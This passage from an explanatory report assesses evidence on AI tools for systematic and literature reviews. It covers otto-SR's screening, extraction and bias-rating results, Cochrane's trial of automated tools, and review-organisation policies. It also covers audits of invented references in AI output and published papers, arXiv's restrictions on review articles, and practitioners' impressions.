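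Another flaw is that the scoring rule treated the original authors' decisions after reading the full texts as correct, so anyone who found a relevant study that those authors had overlooked was marked wrong. Sensitivity also depends only on the relevant records, so the total number of records is a poor guide to how precisely it was measured. Estimating a sensitivity near 97% to within 2 percentage points takes about 300 relevant studies, and more if a system's mistakes cluster in particular reviews.

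### Extracting data

Reviewers next copy out each study's design, participants and results. Otto-SR's team scored 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews and found that Otto-SR got 93.1% right and the human researchers 79.7%. The team had adjudicators settle the correct answers by re-examining the original reviews' data without knowing whose answer was whose, which is fairer than assuming the published figures were right.

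A comparison cited in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) found a much smaller difference, with 91% accuracy for people working with a language model and 89% for people working alone. The AI-assisted figure is close to otto-SR's, so the two comparisons differ mainly in how accurate they found people working alone to be. Some variation is to be expected because different reviews require different data, but the size of AI's lead depends on which human figure one uses.

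The same paper notes that many extraction tests have used only a few articles, sometimes as few as ten. In one such test, ChatGPT was better at extracting explicit facts, such as a study's setting, than subjective information. In paper E, for example, the number of schools would be easier to extract than whether the harder exam made the results unusable.

### Appraising risk of bias

A trial's reported numbers can be accurate but still misleading, for instance because many participants dropped out. Reviewers therefore rate each study with a standard tool: RoB 2 for randomised trials, the Newcastle-Ottawa scale for non-randomised studies, and QUADAS-2 for studies of diagnostic tests.

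Otto-SR's team assessed 345 studies from 12 reviews and measured agreement with adjudicated ratings using Gwet's AC2, where 1 means perfect agreement. Otto-SR scored 0.98 with RoB 2, 0.95 with Newcastle-Ottawa and 0.74 with QUADAS-2. These scores look excellent, particularly since trained reviewers often disagree about RoB 2.

But Gwet's statistic can be high when nearly all the ratings are the same. Suppose two raters assess 100 trials and each rates three different trials as high-risk. They agree on the other 94, and the version of the statistic for two categories is 0.94. Kappa, the measure used for most of the agreement figures earlier, would be −0.03, slightly worse than chance. An AI system could score 0.94 without identifying a single high-risk trial correctly. This may not have happened with otto-SR, but readers would need to know how many studies got each rating to rule it out. The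 team also did not directly compare otto-SR with human researchers at this step.

Other developers give AI a more modest role. *ROBoto2* (2025), for example, describes an interactive system that helps a person assess clinical trials.

### Pooling the results

In a meta-analysis, reviewers combine the results of several studies into a weighted average. In the simplest version, a study with effect y and standard error SE gets the weight w = 1/SE², and

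pooled effect = Σwy / Σw.

Larger studies have smaller standard errors, so they count for more. Suppose four trials with 100 participants each find that a treatment improves sleep by 0.25 standard deviations, and a fifth with 1,600 participants finds no effect. The standard errors are about 0.2 for each small trial and 0.05 for the large one, so their weights are 25 and 400.

| Trials included | Pooled effect | 95% range |
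|---|---|---|
| The four small trials | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| All five | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The large trial and three small ones | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |

A system that missed the large trial would report that the treatment works, while one that missed a small trial would correctly report no clear effect. Both would have found four of the five trials, a sensitivity of 80%. A testing team therefore needs to check how the missed studies change the pooled result, as well as how many were missed.

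Ordinary statistical software can easily do the arithmetic of combining results, and a language model can write the code. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by Nested Knowledge, a company that sells review software, says that RAISE does not accept language models synthesising results across studies themselves and requires reviewers to document any AI-written code. It is harder to decide which studies are similar enough to combine, as with the grades and exam scores in the school-hours papers.

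### Otto-SR's twelve Cochrane reviews

In the main test, otto-SR screened 146,276 records for the 12 Cochrane reviews and extracted data for their primary analyses. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result in the new meta-analysis, and another lost one.

The team reports that otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25). By the usual way of calculating quartiles, that means nine reviews lost no studies and three lost at least one each. Whether the lost studies mattered depends on their size. Because otto-SR updated the reviews as well as repeating them, some of the 50 extra studies may have come out after the original searches, so they may not all be oversights by the Cochrane authors.

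A revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that people played a bigger part in this result than the two-day claim suggests. Two people reviewed every discrepancy, and the meta-analyses used otto-SR's output only after people had verified it. The two days presumably cover only the computer's work. The revised conclusion describes "high performance", but in May 2026 Cao presented the work at a health-economics conference as evidence of "superhuman performance".

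Otto-SR's models may also have learned the contents of the published Cochrane reviews in training. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, advise reviewers to consider not using a tool if its performance claims rest only on its developer's own validation. This general advice fits otto-SR closely, because no independent team seems to have published a replication. The librarian who wrote the UBC page could not assess the program in July 2025 without access to it, and the page still describes it as unreleased in 2026. Newer systems such as *ReviewPilot* (2026), which uses several AI agents for screening and data extraction, and *PARIS* (2026), which aims to carry out whole reviews, are separate projects and don't test otto-SR's results.

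### Cochrane's own trial

Cochrane is now running a trial that avoids several of these problems. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol. Review teams will use AI tools while updating real Cochrane reviews. For abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, the researchers will compare the tools, with and without human help, against the usual human procedure. They can drop a weak tool or add a new one without restarting the trial.

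Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. Otto-SR reached the shortlist of nine and scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, one point more than Laser AI. The final ranking also took other factors into account, so Otto-SR's rejection is not evidence that it was less accurate.

In slides on the trial, Gartlehner gives a planned sample of 10 to 15 review updates and lists the rules for dropping a tool. A screening tool is dropped if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For data extraction, the corresponding limits are 90% and 98%, and a tool is also dropped if more than 3% of its output contains major errors, meaning those that could lead to a wrong conclusion. The fully automated tasks will run ten times in one day to check whether the answers stay the same.

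These rules are stricter than they may appear. A tool as sensitive as the human pairs in the otto-SR study (81.7%) would just pass the first screening rule, but would fail the other if the test included more than about 35 relevant studies. The thresholds come partly from a survey of what people in the field expect, and Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, say that the field has no consensus on how much accuracy is enough.

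Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two listed affiliations, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024, though he has no personal stake in either tool. Cochrane expects results in late 2026. Because review teams will have used the tools in 2026, a success would support the lenient forecast more clearly than the strict one.

### What reviewers may do with AI

In November 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all produce or support evidence reviews, issued a joint position on using AI in them. In it, Flemyng and colleagues write that authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. Authors remain responsible for everything in the review, and people must oversee the AI. Authors must also declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible,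 but generally needn't mention help with spelling or grammar.

Thomas and Hair distinguish two ways of meeting these conditions. For screening, extraction and appraisal, a team can validate the tool on part of its own review and, if the tool does well enough, rely on it for the rest. For drafted text, someone has to check the output itself. None of this allows the autonomous review that otto-SR's early publicity suggested, although the organisations could change their position if trials like Cochrane's go well.

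PRISMA, one of two standard checklists that would also apply to an AI-assisted review, covers reporting. Its 2020 version has 27 items, including the search strategy, the methods of selection and synthesis, and the results, plus a flow diagram of how many records the authors found, excluded and kept. Authors are also expected to report any automation tools they used.

AMSTAR 2 covers the methods of reviews of health-care interventions. It has 16 items, and its designers treat seven as critical:

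- a protocol registered before the review began
- an adequate search
- reasons for excluding individual studies
- the risk of bias in the included studies
- suitable methods of meta-analysis
- attention to risk of bias when interpreting the results
- the likely effect of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished

Under AMSTAR 2, one critical flaw limits confidence in a review to "low", and two or more make it "critically low". A team that admits it did no proper search could satisfy PRISMA's item on reporting the search but fail a critical item in AMSTAR 2.

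AI systems should be able to meet parts of both checklists easily, such as recording a reason for every exclusion. But an assessor can fill in either checklist without opening the included studies, as with the marking scales for narrative reviews. AMSTAR 2 also asks whether two people selected the studies and extracted the data. It was published in 2017, before anyone had to decide whether a language model could count as one of the two.

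### How much this shows about postgraduate ability

Passing these tests would not be enough to show that AI can write a postgraduate narrative review. Systematic reviewers follow a protocol that turns much of the work into thousands of small decisions with fixed criteria, and they combine the numbers with a formula, whereas narrative reviewers have no such rules. In *LitReview Arena*, GPT-5.2 did worst on research suggestions and structure, which accurate screening would not improve.

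Failing these trials would not show that AI falls short of the postgraduate standard either, because much less error is acceptable in a systematic review than in a thesis. Missing five of 50 relevant studies could invalidate a meta-analysis, but a thesis examiner would probably not notice unless one of the five was famous. The doctoral students in Boote and Beile's sample passed even though their weakest area was justifying their choice of literature.

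The trials bear directly on finding and interpreting papers. Otto-SR's comparison group is unusually relevant because it was made up of graduate-level researchers. If the developers' results hold up, AI systems were better than such researchers at screening records and extracting data by mid-2025. That would meet the strict forecast for part of the job, but the evidence comes from one team's tests of its own unreleased program.

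Some students, especially in health sciences, write a systematic review as their thesis, and the steps tested in these trials make up most of their work. They still have to choose the question, design the search, decide what to pool and explain what the answer means, and these are the tasks with the least evidence that AI can do them. In 2024 Paul Glasziou, a specialist in systematic reviews at Bond University, told Pearson that he couldn't say whether full automation was 10 or 100 years away.

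## AI-written reviews in circulation

Researchers and students have been using AI to write about the literature since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some of the results are now in journals and online repositories. Readers seldom know how much of these texts a person wrote. Invented references are the easiest trace of AI to count, because readers can check whether a cited paper exists.

### Invented references in AI output

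*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites early counts in which ChatGPT invented 55% of its references when running on GPT-3.5 and 18% on GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so these counts are now only of historical interest.

Rao and colleagues themselves tested ten newer systems, all with a search tool. They checked every web address cited in the reports these systems had written for DeepResearch Bench. If an address didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy, they counted it as invented. The share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini's deep-research agent, with OpenAI's agent at 3.5%. Gemini's agent, whose reports had scored highest for quality, cited 113 addresses per report, so about 15 were invented, compared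 with one or two in a report from OpenAI's agent.

These rates may be somewhat too high, although Rao and colleagues call them lower bounds. A real page counts as invented if the archive never saved it. A system can also attach a made-up address to a real paper, which inconveniences the reader but doesn't mean the source is invented.

In a second test, on questions from 32 academic fields, 8.5% of the addresses from GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and 9.4% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't work. Some of these were real pages that had gone offline. The team then gave the models a program for checking links and let them correct their own answers to 435 of the questions. GPT-5.1's share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and Claude's from 4.9% to 0.8%. So by the strict deadline a developer could remove nearly all the dead links from a report with little effort, though checking that each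 page supports the claim is much harder.

### Invented references in published papers

Two large audits have looked for invented references in published papers. In the first, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

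The second audit is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind *LitReview Arena*. It searched for the titles of 111 million references and measured the share it could not find. A small share had always been untraceable because of typing errors and obscure sources, so the audit counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. The last column below shows these rates multiplied by the average number of references per paper in each collection.

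| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Invented references per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science) | 0.39% | 12 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 17 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 1.91% | 121 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 14 |

The two audits' estimates differ by a factor of more than 40. Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, or about 1.4 per affected paper. With one paper in 458 affected, that is about 0.3 invented references per 100 biomedical papers in 2025. The other audit implies 14.

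The methods explain at least part of the gap. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that Topaz's team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, which are permanent identifiers for published works. The team therefore missed any invented reference without one. The title search could overcount, because it would also include real sources that the databases don't list, if authors have started citing more of them. The true figure probably lies between the two. Both audits show a steep rise from about the middle of 2024, and that rise is better established than the figure itself.

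Zhao, Wang and colleagues also extrapolate a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025 from data that end in August. Newspapers could easily mistake this estimate for a count.

Even the higher rates are far below the 18% or 55% of references that early ChatGPT invented. Most references in these papers presumably never came from a chatbot, and authors removed some of the bad ones, so the rate in published papers is a poor measure of how often AI invents sources. Misreadings of sources are still far more common than invented sources and affect roughly one in six medical quotations.

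In the audit by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, papers with invented references had senior authors who had published much less than those of comparable papers (62% less on arXiv, 73% less on SSRN). On SSRN, about half of these senior authors had published nothing before. This has some bearing on students, since someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist. The invented references also tended to name authors who were already prominent, as did the real references in the same papers to a lesser extent, which suggests that AI was steering people towards famous work. A literature review built on AI suggestions could therefore have an accurate reference list and still neglect less-known studies.

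### What peer reviewers miss

Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

Computer-science conferences have also accepted papers with invented citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper had three to five reviewers. The 53 papers are about 1% of those scanned, and the data come from GPTZero, which sells detection software. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) counted nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports only 30 invented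 references in 14 papers, but the number at the field's main conference rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

Few of these papers are literature reviews. The best evidence on reviews is İlter's audit of 50 surveys about language models, which first reported that 17% of the citations could not be resolved. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) rechecked them and found that his software had caused nearly all of these failures, mainly by misreading the PDFs. None of the 939 references he had called phantoms was invented, which is a reason for caution about other evidence on this subject. The new audit found 13 invented references among 9,012 (0.14%), and 11 of them were in two surveys, so at least 46 of the 50 surveys had none.

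Nine of the 13 combined a real paper's subject with invented authors and an altered title or venue. These are hard to catch automatically, and a comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

Checking software also raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tried five programs on 104 references from three documents; 33 of the references were invented or otherwise faulty. The most sensitive program caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. If it did equally well on İlter's surveys, it would catch 12 or 13 invented references and raise about 4,560 false alarms, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. Three documents are far too few for a reliable error rate, but a claim that a large share of some literature is fabricated still raises the question of whether a person checked the flagged references.

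### arXiv stops taking unreviewed surveys

arXiv changed how it handles reviews on 31 October 2025. Under the practice announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer-science section considers a review article or position paper only after a journal or conference has accepted it and peer review is complete. Moderators had previously let some unreviewed ones through at their discretion.

404 Media, a technology news site, quotes arXiv's reasons. Language models had made review articles quick to produce, and the section was receiving hundreds a month. arXiv said most of them were "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues".

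The complaint that AI-written reviews read like annotated bibliographies is more informative about the forecast than any count of invented references. An annotated bibliography summarises papers one by one, without synthesising them or identifying what is missing. But people write weak reviews like this too, and most of the doctoral students in Boote and Beile's sample apparently passed with very little synthesis.

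arXiv published no figures on how many of the rejected reviews were AI-written. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tried to supply them, using two methods of detecting AI text. AI-generated text had increased in all kinds of arXiv paper and was more common in reviews than elsewhere. Reviews are a small part of arXiv, though, and the estimated number of AI-generated papers that were not reviews was almost six times higher. The rule therefore leaves most of the AI-generated papers alone, while the section on computers and society could lose half its papers.

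### How much of the literature AI is writing

The number of papers has grown very fast since 2024. According to arXiv's own figures, reported by Gault (2026), monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

AI is not the only possible cause, and estimates of its share vary with what one counts. A January 2026 preprint, mentioned in ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing*, estimated that about one biomedical paper in eight contains AI-generated text. That would include papers written entirely by a chatbot as well as papers whose authors wrote every argument themselves and used a chatbot only to improve the English. Detection software analyses wording, so it can't identify who chose the sources or thought of the conclusion. These estimates show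 that researchers use the tools, but not that the tools can write a review that would pass, since researchers may use them to save time on reviews that would not.

arXiv has kept tightening its rules. It allows AI as a tool if authors disclose it, but since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked the AI's output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* gives two examples of such evidence, invented references and leftover remarks from the chatbot, such as an offer of a 200-word summary. In October arXiv limited each researcher to two submissions a month. Conferences have started to act as well. The organisers of ACL 2026, a language-technology conference, issued a statement on rejecting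 papers with invented references without review, after final checks had found such references in more than 100 papers they had already accepted.

All these rules punish carelessness. An author who removed the chatbot's remarks and checked that each reference existed could submit an AI-written review with no synthesis and break only the disclosure rule.

### Why good AI reviews are hard to see

The AI-written reviews that come to light are a poor guide to the quality of AI reviews in general, because bad ones are easier to detect. Suppose students and researchers submit 1,000 reviews written almost entirely by AI, of which 700 are good enough for a master's degree, and obvious traces give away 20% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. The public would hear about 60 bad reviews and 7 good ones, and conclude that about 90% of AI reviews are bad. If only 300 of the 1,000 were good, the public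 would hear about 140 bad reviews and 3 good ones, and the figure would be about 98%. The known cases would look much the same, even though fewer than half as many reviews were good.

Embarrassing cases therefore can't settle the question, however many there are. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* includes an item on an editorial in a higher education journal, which the journal's own editors co-wrote. At least nine of its 31 references don't exist or list the wrong journal or authors. The editorial shows that unchecked text can get published, but it isn't a literature review, and the bad references are only a sign that AI may have been involved.

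Successes are no easier to interpret. For a published AI review to count in favour of the forecast, its authors would have to say which system they used, what they told it, how many drafts they discarded and how much of the text they rewrote. Authors seldom disclose all of this. Without these details, someone who read only the edited version of the food-systems review could easily have credited Claude with the researchers' work.

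How much publication shows about a review's quality also depends on the journal. Some journals will publish almost anything for a fee, and did so long before chatbots. Even acceptance by a respectable journal is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers there miss references to papers that don't exist, and a reviewer who misses those is unlikely to notice that a real paper was misread.

### What people who use the tools report

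People who write reviews for a living can tell how much work an AI draft leaves them to do, which the audits can't measure. Two of them, writing within a few weeks of the strict deadline, reached quite different conclusions.

An evidence-synthesis practitioner, commenting online on AI's progress in 2025, thought that research agents had improved a lot that year but were still far from producing what an average PhD could. The practitioner considered Elicit and Edison Scientific the ones to watch, but said they still struggled to cite adequate sources for their claims. General deep-research agents had also improved a good deal, but they included nonsense from press releases and blog posts even when told to leave it out. The practitioner was more hopeful about tools that extract data and leave the synthesis to experts, and warned that people who don't know a subject will be impressed by reports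 that an expert would find inadequate.

The favourable account comes from Ali Shiri, a professor of information science and a vice-dean of graduate studies at the University of Alberta. In *Beyond search*, Shiri (2026) describes three tools he has used, Consensus, Elicit and Undermind. He says they offer "unprecedented capabilities" to find, analyse and synthesise evidence. When he asked Undermind about the ethical risks of using generative AI with Indigenous data, it returned a report that divided the research into eight themes and identified the groups working on them. Such a search takes about ten minutes. Elicit can extract data from up to 500 papers, and Consensus identifies research gaps. His main criticism is that Consensus sometimes reports a study's claims without its sample size or limitations, an omission that would mislead a reader of paper E in the school-hours example.

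Each account is one person's impressions rather than a test, with no count of errors and no student's review for comparison, and the practitioner's comment doesn't describe a particular task. The two also contradict each other less than they seem to. Shiri considered whether the tools help a researcher who will go on to read the papers and write the review, and he wants graduate students trained to verify the tools' output. The practitioner considered whether the finished report is as good as one by someone with a doctorate, which is much closer to the forecast, though that standard may still be higher than an examiner's.
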